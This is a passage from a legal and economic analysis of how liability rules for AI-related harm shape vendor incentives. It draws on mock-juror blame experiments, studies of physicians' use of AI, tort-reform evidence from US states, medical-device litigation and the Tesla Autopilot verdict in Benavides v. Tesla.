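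Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways, because there are two reasonable views of what should happen to the AI's share. If the AI is like an employee, the vendor should take on all of it, as employers do for their workers' negligence. If the AI is more like a defendant who cannot pay, the remaining parties should divide its share in proportion to their fault, as US courts and statutes usually require when they reallocate such a share. The second participant's answer counts as blame leakage by the first standard but not by the second.

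A shift counted as leakage only if it exceeded a tenth of the AI's original share and was at least one percentage point. The second column omits two answers that put all the fault on the AI, because they left no other shares to scale up.

| Who received the leaked blame | Vendor expected to take it all | Proportional scaling expected |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
| User only | 31 | 13 |
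| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Neither | 26 | 69 |
| Total answers | 97 | 95 |

Blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers (73%) by the first standard and in 26 of 95 (27%) by the second. The lower figure is the better evidence that removing the AI changes people's view of the others, because someone who only scales up the others' shares has not changed their mind about anyone. Even that figure may include second thoughts unrelated to the AI, because Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that answered again with the AI still on the list, although they reminded everyone of their earlier answers.

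Blame that shifts to the victim reduces his compensation however much money the defendants have, and in the few states where any fault bars recovery, he gets nothing. The victim loses no compensation if the blame shifts to a user who can pay. In the missed-bleed case, the patient did nothing wrong, so any shifted blame would probably go to the radiologist and the hospital.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described this pattern in 2019. She called the human operator closest to an automated system a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The experiment supports her idea only in part, because in the leaked manuscript and data loss cases the user was nearest to the machine, but blame also moved to victims who had never used it.

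Leakage could change whether the vendor makes the $2.5 million fix. Suppose a juror in the missed-bleed case first gives the hospital and radiologist 45% of the fault, the triage tool 20% and its vendor 35%. If the vendor takes on the tool's share, it has 55%. Under strict liability, the fix would then save it $2.75 million a year, so it makes the fix. If the juror scales up the other shares instead, the vendor has about 44%. The fix would save it $2.19 million, so it skips the fix. If all 20 points go to the hospital and radiologist, the fix would save the vendor only $1.75 million, and it again skips the fix.

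Most mock jurors assigned no fault to the AI. If a quarter of juries moved 20 percentage points of fault from the tool to the hospital, the vendor's average share would fall by five points. That would change a vendor's decision only if its share were already close to the 50% it needs to make the fix worthwhile.

In a 2023 study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues summarise, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. Juries in most states cannot make that distinction, because the fault percentages they assign also determine who pays.

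### Ranking the parties and sizing their shares

The vendor's incentive also depends on whether taking more care reduces its share. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had helped cause the harm, whether it should have prevented it, and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. They ranked the parties by these answers and compared the ranking with the percentages.

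When both parties had caused the harm unintentionally and one ranked higher, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the percentages were randomly reassigned among the parties. When two parties had identical answers, their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% by chance.

These mock jurors were fairly consistent about who was more at fault, but much less so about how much more. The results are mildly encouraging for the sliding share Golding recommends, since participants gave less fault to a party they thought could not have prevented the harm. But a vendor deciding whether to spend $2.5 million on a fix needs to know if it would lower the vendor's share by three percentage points or by thirty, and its lawyers could not work that out from answers like these.

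### When jurors know what a percentage is worth

Where joint liability starts at 51% of the fault, a juror who wants the victim to be paid could raise a vendor's share from 50% to 51% and make the vendor liable for the whole loss instead of half.

In the third round of the experiment, a third of the participants learned only rules without thresholds. Each of the others learned one of four rules with a threshold. Two of these rules made a defendant jointly liable, one at any fault above zero and the other at 51% or more. The other two barred the victim from recovering anything, one if the victim had any fault and the other if the victim's fault was 50% or more. A calculator converted everyone's percentages into dollars.

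Few participants used this information to change the outcome. Among those who learned of a threshold, 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among those who did not learn of one. None of the four rules alone had a statistically detectable effect. Together, they raised the chance of an answer on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6.

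The participants who did move a share of fault across a legal threshold rarely mentioned the money. One raised the vendor's fault for the leaked manuscript from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming, though nothing in the case indicated this, that the vendor had led the editor to think the file would be safe. The change raised the maximum the victim could collect from the vendor from $10,000 to $95,000. Another cut the victim's fault for the data loss from 50% to 49%, which restored his right to compensation, and justified the new figure in almost the same words as the old one.

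The result is weakest for the rule that bars recovery by a victim with any fault. Only 23% of answers in the relevant groups started from a victim share between 1% and 20%, where a juror might be tempted to lower it to zero. Participants also did not know whether either defendant could pay, so they had less reason to push the vendor over a joint-liability threshold than a juror who suspects that the user cannot pay. The effect may be larger in actual trials, since studies of verdicts find that juries are less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where that bars recovery.

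Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could safely apply joint and several liability to vendors and users who handle generative AI carelessly, because jurors would not invent fault to reach a rich vendor's money. Joint and several liability would help a victim when blame has shifted to a user who cannot pay, but not when it has shifted to the victim. It would also do little for safety if the user is an insured hospital, because after contribution the hospital would still bear the loss for any blame shifted to it.

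### When a driver and a car both fail

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and Bonnefon, 2020) reports five studies using scenarios in which a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars have two drivers. The first drives, and the second watches and can take over. Either can be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on scales from 0 to 100, so the two drivers' ratings did not have to add up to 100.

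When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, and whether that driver was human made no reliable difference in the first study. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more. The gap in blame was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 participants in the relevant conditions.

Participants also blamed the machine less when it shared control of the car with a person. In the second study, a fully automated car that failed to swerve scored 75.6 for blame. When a human was standing by and also failed to act, the machine scored 59.5 for the same mistake.

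The triage tool and the radiologist who both miss the bleed are in a similar position, since the tool goes first and the radiologist can correct it. People might therefore blame a vendor less when a radiologist can correct its tool than when the tool works alone, even if the two tools are equally bad.

However, the gap shrank in a larger and more representative sample. Awad and colleagues presented the crashes as newspaper stories to 375 people and found a gap of 10.7 points. When they repeated the study with 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population, the gap was 2.6 points, with the machine scoring about 66. The gap was in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may put too little pressure on car makers and suggest that federal safety rules may be necessary. A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that warning, because real jurors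 would also hear evidence about the car's design.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that machine drivers received more blame than human drivers across a range of situations. It also found that mistakes in simple situations attracted more blame than mistakes in new or complex ones. Machines can get more blame here and less in other cases if people judge them harshly in general but go easier on them when a human who should have stepped in has also failed. On that reading, the vendor of a radiology tool would get more blame if the tool missed an obvious bleed than if it missed a subtle one, and a radiologist's signature on the report would reduce the vendor's blame in both cases.

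### Doctors who follow or overrule the tool

Experiments on medical AI have tested how jurors judge doctors who use it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, showed a nationally representative sample of American adults a case in which a hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or five times that dose. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with a higher score meaning less risk of liability.

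About 2,000 people completed the survey, and the analysis covers the 1,356 who passed the checks. For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the court.

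| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In all four groups, people judged a doctor who followed the AI's advice to give the standard dose more favorably than one who overruled it. But the advantage among Americans fell from 1.9 points (1.14 standard deviations) in 2020 to 0.7 points (about 0.4 standard deviations) in 2023. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, Tobia and colleagues found a small advantage for accepting it, while Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference in any of their groups. The safest reading is that agreeing with an AI system protects a doctor who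 is also following normal practice, though less than the first study suggested.

A second line of research is closer to the case of the missed bleed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one of its two cases, a radiologist misses a brain bleed in a stroke patient, who sues. The table shows how often participants sided with the patient.

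| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing, no AI in the case | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and it sometimes misses bleeds | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The second row matches our patient's situation. The tool's mistake seems to help the radiologist a little, but the six-point gap could be due to chance, since each condition had at most about 270 people. The effect is much larger in the third row, where participants learned the tool's false omission rate, the share of scans rated normal that are actually abnormal. Only a third of them sided with the patient. This gives the radiologist's lawyer good reason to tell the jury how often the tool is wrong. Only the radiologist was on trial in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether jurors would have moved the blame to the vendor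 or concluded that nobody was at fault.

A hospital's workflow can also change how jurors judge its radiologists. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up from the same group, announced by Penn State in March 2026, 282 mock jurors were told about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The patient's injury was the same in both cases, and the extra reading would take up some of the time that the tool was meant to save.

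These results give radiologists a reason to agree with the tool. When it flags a scan, agreeing could lead to the defensive medicine Bernstein has warned about. When it misses a bleed, agreeing weakens the human check in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

These studies compare a doctor who follows the AI with one who does not, while Awad and colleagues compare a human driver with the machine that shares control of the car. Agreeing with a machine can therefore protect a doctor even though sharing control with one exposes a driver to blame. A radiologist who trusted the tool could be blamed less than a colleague who ignored it and still be blamed more than the vendor.

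### How far mock jurors resemble real ones

The participants were not typical jurors. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree who had already completed 100 or more online studies, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 people for failing comprehension questions, whereas jurors who misunderstand the facts stay on the jury. The results were similar when the 693 were included. In the 2023 replication, the American sample fell from 2,291 to 1,202.

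Each participant also decided alone after reading a few paragraphs, whereas real jurors hear from lawyers and expert witnesses and then deliberate. A juror who wanted to blame the machine would have to persuade the others. In the missed-bleed trial, the hospital's lawyer would argue that the vendor is responsible for the tool's mistakes, and the vendor's lawyer would reply that a radiologist made the final decision. Leakage might disappear if jurors accepted the first argument and become much larger if they accepted the second.

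The verdict form in a real trial would not list the AI system, so jurors would begin at the equivalent of Nguyen and colleagues' second round, without first having assigned the AI a percentage of the blame. The experiment cannot show whether blame would shift in the same way without that first step.

The largest gap is that none of these experiments had mock jurors split the fault between a named vendor and a professional whom the victim had relied on. In the medical studies, the doctor was the only defendant. Awad and colleagues combined ratings of the car with ratings of the company that made it, and did not ask anyone to divide damages. Nguyen and colleagues did ask for percentages, but their users were a fan, a friend, a neighbour and an editor doing a favour, none of whom owed the victim the care that a radiologist owes a patient. The 33% share in the missed-bleed example is therefore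 an assumption, and a jury could plausibly give the vendor 10% or 60%.

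## What happened when liability rules changed outside AI

Changes in US state law show how defendants respond when the rule for sharing losses changes. Joint and several liability was once the usual rule, but from the mid-1980s most states limited it, often by exempting defendants with less than half of the fault. Because states acted in different years, economists can compare injuries in states that had and had not changed the rule.

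This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose accidental deaths fell by 10% in a state that changed its rule and by 7% over the same years in states that did not. The method attributes the extra 3 percentage points to the rule change.

Comparing the two groups of states is valid only if they would otherwise have followed similar paths. Most states passed their reforms because liability insurance seemed to be getting more expensive and harder to get, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2004), and a state that passes a reform in a bad year might have improved without it. Legislatures also often passed several reforms together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The recorded dates can be wrong too, as in ATRA's list, which puts New Mexico's reform in 1987 although the state's courts had adopted it in 1982.

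### Accidental deaths

*Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) uses US death certificates from 1981 to 2004. It excludes car crashes, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits. Falls, suffocation, drowning and fires caused more than half of the remaining deaths. The model controls for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, a separate trend in each state, and factors such as income, unemployment and alcohol consumption.

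Limiting joint and several liability reduced these deaths by 2.8%, or by 3.4% after controlling for other tort reforms. If every state had limited it, between 1,400 and 1,700 fewer people would have died each year. Deaths fell by about 6% among children under six and by 4% to 5% among people aged 65 or over. Carvell and colleagues found no clear effect on working-age adults.

Several checks support the result. The reforms had no significant effect on deaths from car crashes or overdoses. Deaths outside hospitals fell as well, so better treatment of the injured is an unlikely explanation. Death rates did not shift in the two years before a reform, and the effect grew from 2.1% for reforms less than two years old to 4.6% for those more than five years old.

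The earlier *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) found no significant effect from the same type of reform. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to overdoses, which rose quickly for reasons unrelated to tort law, and partly to the state trends in their model. Leaving out overdoses is reasonable, but a 3% effect that depends on such choices is open to dispute.

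Rubin and Shepherd also suggest that tort reform can save lives by lowering liability costs, which can make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them. This explanation fits the later result poorly. In Carvell and colleagues' data, caps on damages for pain and suffering had no clear effect on deaths, and reforms that deduct a victim's insurance payments from the award raised deaths by about 4.5%. Both kinds of reform reduce what defendants pay, so both should have saved lives if lower costs were the reason.

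### Births

Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, studied a setting closer to the missed bleed, because a doctor and a hospital share responsibility for a delivery. They used a 10% sample of US births from 1989 to 2001 in states that had changed their tort laws, and controlled for county differences and state trends. They counted a reform only if it required a defendant to bear at least 50% of the fault before owing the whole award.

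| Outcome | After limits on joint and several liability | After caps on pain and suffering damages |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | Down about 7% | Up about 5% |
| Preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding | Down 13% | Up 6% |
| Complications doctors can seldom prevent, such as breech birth | No effect | No effect |
| Low scores for the baby's health at birth | No effect | No effect |

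Some of the best evidence comes from liability limits that courts struck down. A new limit does not apply to injuries that have already happened, but when a court finds a limit unconstitutional, the old rule returns even for earlier injuries. Doctors who expect such a ruling therefore have a reason to change how they practice beforehand. Preventable complications rose in the 12 months before courts struck down limits on joint liability, but did not change in the 12 months before new limits took effect.

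Most states had already limited joint liability by 1989, so the estimates rest on the smaller number that changed the rule later. Leaving out any one large state, or the states whose reforms covered only malpractice, made little difference. A later study by Iizuka of hospital records from 1994 to 2007 also found that limiting joint liability reduced preventable complications, according to the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. The evidence on deaths in hospital is less settled. Carvell and colleagues cite a 1996 study of elderly heart patients by Kessler and McClellan as showing that such reforms reduced deaths, while Currie and MacLeod describe the same study as finding no significant effect on health.

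### Why limiting liability could make people more careful

These results fit poorly with the simple view that a defendant who owes less takes less care. Under joint liability, a doctor has less to lose if the patient is likely to collect everything from the hospital, the "deep pocket". Under several liability, the patient has to pursue the doctor for the doctor's share, and the hospital has a reason to show the court what the doctor did wrong.

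Currie and MacLeod acknowledge that the reform would have changed nothing if contribution had worked perfectly. Their results therefore suggest that the defendant who paid the patient often did not recover the other defendants' shares.

Fewer lawsuits could also explain part of the pattern. Avraham (2007), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms on Medical Malpractice*, found that limits on joint liability reduced the annual number of malpractice payments between 1991 and 1998. That drop could reflect fewer injuries or fewer claims worth bringing, but fewer claims alone would not explain why preventable complications fell.

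Whether a similar reform would make an AI vendor more careful depends on which defendant can pay the full damages. Suppose patients hurt by the triage tool collect everything from well-insured hospitals, and the hospitals recover the vendor's 33% share in one case out of five. The vendor then pays 6.6% of losses on average, so a fix that prevents five $1 million injuries saves it $330,000. Under several liability, if every patient sued the vendor for its share, the same fix would save it $1.65 million. The vendor still wouldn't adopt the $2.5 million fix, but it would adopt any equally effective fix that cost less than $1.65 million.

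The effect reverses if the vendor is a large company and its customers are small clinics that cannot pay, because several liability then reduces what the vendor owes. The vendor also would not pay more if a third of the damages were too little to justify suing it.

Insurance shields the doctors in these studies from most of the financial loss from a malpractice claim, so Currie and MacLeod argue that doctors mainly fear the time, the stress and the damage to their reputation. A national data bank that hospitals can search records every malpractice payment made on a doctor's behalf, but its reporting rule creates no equivalent record when a software company settles a claim.

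Sharing damages can also lead to too much care. Carvell and colleagues count deaths but not the cost of the extra precautions.

### When doctors owe less, inventors make fewer devices

If liability makes doctors want safer tools, reducing that liability should reduce demand for them. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, review their own study of this effect between 1985 and 2005. When a state capped pain and suffering damages, patenting of medical devices there fell by an average of 15%. The fall was largest in the medical fields where doctors were most likely to face a claim.

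This is real-world support for the argument that a user's liability can pass back to a tool's maker through the tool's price. Doctors who fear lawsuits want better monitoring and diagnostic devices, and companies invent them. But a count of patents cannot show whether any device became more accurate, or whether hospitals could tell if it had. The caps also had no apparent effect on the most valuable patents, so patients may have lost less than one would expect from the 15% figure.

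### A supplier that paid for another company's product

Jaw implants are the closest precedent for an AI company facing lawsuits over someone else's product. Vitek was the leading US maker in the 1980s. Its implants began to break apart and damage patients' bones, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied one of the materials. In all, 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits, according to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019).

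Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit. The law already protected suppliers of sound components from liability for a finished product, but they still had to pay to prove in court that the protection applied to them.

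DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which were facing lawsuits over silicone breast implants, did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as the main reason.

Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model in which a supplier sells one material to a small risky market and a large safe one. The most that customers in the risky market will pay is spread evenly between zero and $1 a unit above the supplier's costs. With no liability, the supplier charges 50 cents above cost and half of the customers buy. If it expects to lose 50 cents a unit to lawsuits, it charges 75 cents above cost and a quarter buy. If it expects to lose $1 or more a unit, it leaves the risky market because no price would be profitable.

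One study compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting was 36% lower than if it had kept pace with the other devices. Applications to sell new high-risk implants fell by about half. Patenting fell among companies of every size and for patents of every quality, although the six largest companies cut back less.

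The timing alone cannot prove that the suppliers' withdrawal was the cause, since patients might have become afraid of implants or implant makers might have feared lawsuits. But US inventors cut back more than foreign ones, who could more easily buy materials elsewhere, and hospital data showed no drop in implant operations. The suppliers' own patenting of these materials did not fall, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

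Leaving a market can be an extreme form of overdeterrence because it removes useful products along with harmful ones. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year. They call the figure illustrative because it does not fully count the injuries the missing devices might have caused.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets a material supplier get out of lawsuits over an implant early if it took no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and its material was not defective. Four or five years later, implant patenting had caught up again. The Act may not be the only cause, because device makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers stronger indemnities.

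An AI company that sells a general-purpose model to the triage vendor is in much the same position as DuPont. If it earns $1 a scan, or $100,000 a year, two lawsuits a year at DuPont's average cost would exceed that even if it won both. It could forbid medical uses in its terms of service, but hospitals would then lose every tool built on the model, good or bad. Galasso and Luo say this problem is likely to arise in AI because many of the companies that build on such inputs are start-ups that would go bankrupt after a large claim.

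The comparison is weaker on safety, because DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer, but a model's developer can reduce the model's errors. An exemption like the 1998 Act would keep the developer in the market but might remove its incentive to reduce those errors. The conditions could also discourage testing, since a developer that helped the triage vendor test the tool on images from older scanners might lose its protection. It would also be harder to decide whether a model was defective. A batch of polymer either meets its specification or does not, but a model that is usually right will sometimes give a wrong answer even when it is working as designed.

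### When the maker itself is the defendant

The triage vendor would be selling the finished product, so lawsuits against device makers are a better guide to its behaviour. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the same kind. Other companies selling that kind of device also slowed their applications, but by less.

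Unlike the implant suppliers, these companies returned to the market, and applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Other kinds of device were unaffected. Devices introduced during or after the lawsuits were also safer, judging partly by reports of deaths and injuries. A company that depends on a product for its income has more reason to fix it than one that earns a few thousand dollars from a component.

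*Punishing Robots* gives a formula for why liability can push a company either way. The effort a company puts into a new product is

(*b*ₙ − *b*ₒ) + (*r*ₒ − *r*ₙ) × *H*

where *b* is the profit from a product before liability, *r* is its chance of injuring someone, *H* is the expected cost to the company of an injury, and the subscripts stand for the new and old products. If the new product is safer, a higher *H* increases the effort. If it is riskier, a higher *H* reduces it. A retrained triage tool falls in the first group. A tool that reads scans without a radiologist might fall in the second, at least until somebody has measured its error rate.

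Very high liability may discourage research spending. Viscusi and Moore studied large US manufacturers in the early 1980s and found that companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, except where those costs were very high. They compared companies during a single period, so the study cannot show that liability caused the differences in spending.

Lawsuits can also delay a repair. Galasso and Luo point out that a plaintiff may use a design change as evidence that the original was defective, although states differ on whether courts will admit it. Lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit. An AI vendor could correct every copy of its tool with one update, but that update could become evidence in every pending lawsuit.

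From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept some injury reports, covering 100 kinds of medical device, in an undisclosed database. Galasso and Luo found that whether reports were public significantly affected how likely patients were to sue. An AI vendor's chance of facing a claim may therefore depend on whether anyone publishes its tool's failures.

### One tool in fifty states

A doctor decides how careful to be with each patient under one state's law, but an AI vendor usually makes one decision for all its customers, so its incentive is an average over every state where it sells.

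Suppose a state with 2% of the triage tool's scans moves the whole loss to the vendor, while the vendor still bears 33% everywhere else. The vendor's average share of losses rises to 34.3%. The fix now saves it about $1.72 million a year instead of $1.65 million, so it still skips the fix. The vendor's share would pass 50% only if states with at least a quarter of all scans made the same change.

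The hospitals in that one state would be affected much more. They would save $67 a scan in expected damages, but a vendor that charges one national price would spread the cost over all its customers and raise the price by only $1.34. The hospitals would therefore have a reason to use the tool more and check it less. Helland and colleagues (2018), whose work Galasso and Luo summarise, made this argument about prescription drugs. When a company must charge the same price everywhere, moving liability onto it in one small state can increase sales of a harmful product there.

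This also limits what future studies of AI can learn by comparing states. If enough states changed their rules to make the vendor adopt the fix, hospitals everywhere would get the updated tool. Injuries would also fall in states that had kept the old rule, so the comparison would show little or no effect even though the reform had worked.

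## Verdicts and court records in cases involving AI and software

In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The case concerned Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. Unlike the mock verdicts in the experiments, this one requires Tesla to pay.

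The driver, George McGee, was a private motorist, not a professional user, but like the radiologist he had the last chance to catch the machine's mistake.

### The crash and the case against Tesla

On 25 April 2019 McGee drove his Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending to look for a dropped phone, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

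According to the defence law firm WSHB, the judge dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims before trial. Claims about the car's design and warnings went to the jury. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot lacked geofencing to restrict where drivers could switch it on, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

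Tesla blamed McGee alone. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) stressed that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that he admitted he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. It also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that the plaintiffs' experts never named one with all three features. That argument is stronger against the braking claim than against the other two, because General Motors was already selling a Cadillac that allowed hands-free driving only on mapped highways and monitored the driver with a camera.

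The plaintiffs also had evidence that injured people rarely get. An independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told them did not exist, and in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said on a Bloomberg podcast that the recovered data showed the car had detected the end of the road and the parked vehicle but never alerted the driver or braked.

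### From a 33% share to $243 million

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), $70 million of that was for Angulo and a combined $59 million was for Benavides Leon's parents. Tesla owes 33% of each award.

| Plaintiff | Loss found by the jury | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| First parent | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| Second parent | $24 million | $7.92 million |
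| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. In total, Tesla owed $242.57 million. Some headlines reported $329 million, which is the punitive award plus the full $129 million in compensatory damages, not just Tesla's share.

McGee's 67% share comes to $86.43 million. He wasn't on trial because he had already settled, as *CarComplaints* noted in *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*. Florida uses several liability, so Tesla does not owe his share, and the plaintiffs bear whatever part of it his settlement did not cover. In a state with pure joint and several liability, they could have tried to collect the whole $129 million from Tesla, minus a credit for the settlement.

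Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the $243 million verdict, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Refusing would have been the right decision if Tesla could have lost at most 33% of the compensatory damages, or $42.57 million. With a possible judgment of $243 million, and leaving out legal costs, refusing made financial sense only if Tesla put the chance of that judgment below about 25%.

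### The appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla.

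The punitive award makes up most of the money at stake. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant", and the parties disagree about which figure to multiply. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla wants the court to multiply only its $42.57 million share. It cites a 2023 tobacco case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared a punitive award with the damages left after the reduction for fault. Tesla concedes that the Florida Supreme Court did not expressly settle how to read the cap. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of the compensatory award.

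| Result of the appeal | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla's total | As a share of the $129 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million | 188% |
| Punitive award cut to three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million | 132% |
| Punitive award cut to match Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million | 66% |
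| No punitive award | $42.57 million | $0 | $42.57 million | 33% |
| Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0% |

The fourth result is a real possibility. In February 2025, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court barred punitive claims against Tesla over another fatal crash from 2019. It ruled that the driver's widow had not shown the company likely knew its system would cause death or serious injury (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). The court relied on Autopilot being state of the art and meeting industry standards. Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow the state's appeals courts unless they have reason to think the state's Supreme Court would disagree.

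*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, argues that the verdict will make products less safe. The plaintiffs claimed only that cars with Autopilot need geofencing and a driver camera, so Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving Autopilot out. The Chamber expects other companies to conclude that they can avoid liability in the same way. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for threats that don't exist and cause a rear-end collision.

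Suppliers did abandon jaw implants, so this worry has a precedent. But Tesla is more like the device makers that returned to the market after lawsuits over their own products, because driver assistance is central to its business.

### How punitive damages offset a small share

At a 33% share under strict liability, the triage tool vendor's $2.5 million fix would cost it $850,000 a year more than it saves in liability. Punitive damages could close that gap. Suppose a jury can add them only if the vendor skipped the fix. If the law caps them at three times the vendor's own share of a $1 million loss, an award can reach $990,000, and one that size a year, among ten injuries, is enough. If the cap equals the vendor's share, an award can reach only $330,000, and it takes three a year. If the cap is three times the whole loss, an award can reach $3 million, and one every three years is enough.

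The baseline matters most for a vendor with a very small share of the fault. At 10%, the net baseline limits the vendor's total to 40% of the loss, while the gross baseline allows 310%. Tesla's motion gives the extreme example of a defendant 1% at fault for a $300,000 loss, who would owe $3,000 in compensation and, under the gross baseline, up to $900,000 in punitive damages. For deterrence, the right total depends on how often the vendor avoids paying. A vendor that pays in one case out of five needs to pay five times its share when it does, and a strict cap based on the net baseline might not allow that. A vendor that patients always sue needs no multiple, and a large punitive award would push it into excessive precautions.

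But few AI vendors will face such awards. To win one, a Florida plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. A vendor that never thought to test its tool on older scanners would probably be merely negligent. A vendor that knew the tool missed bleeds on those scanners and kept selling it without a warning would be at greater risk of such an award.

It is also unclear what conduct the Miami jury meant to punish. Cummings believes the jurors were reacting to Tesla's handling of the crash data. Tesla makes a similar argument in its motion, complaining that the judge ruled this evidence irrelevant to punitive damages only after the jury had heard it throughout the trial. If they are right, the award gives companies more reason to preserve data than to build safer cars. The plaintiffs' lawyers also pointed to Tesla's net worth of about $77 billion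 and called $236 million a rounding error. A start-up selling triage software has no comparable net worth for a jury to consider when setting an award.

### If the driver had been the one hurt

McGee's victims were bystanders, and the jury assigned them no fault. If McGee had been injured and sued Tesla, and the jury had split the fault the same way, he would have received nothing in most US states, because they bar recovery by plaintiffs who bear more than half of the fault (in some states, half or more). California and New York only reduce the award, so he could still have collected 33% of his losses there. Florida did the same when the crash happened, but in 2023 it barred recovery by plaintiffs more than 50% at fault, except in medical negligence cases.

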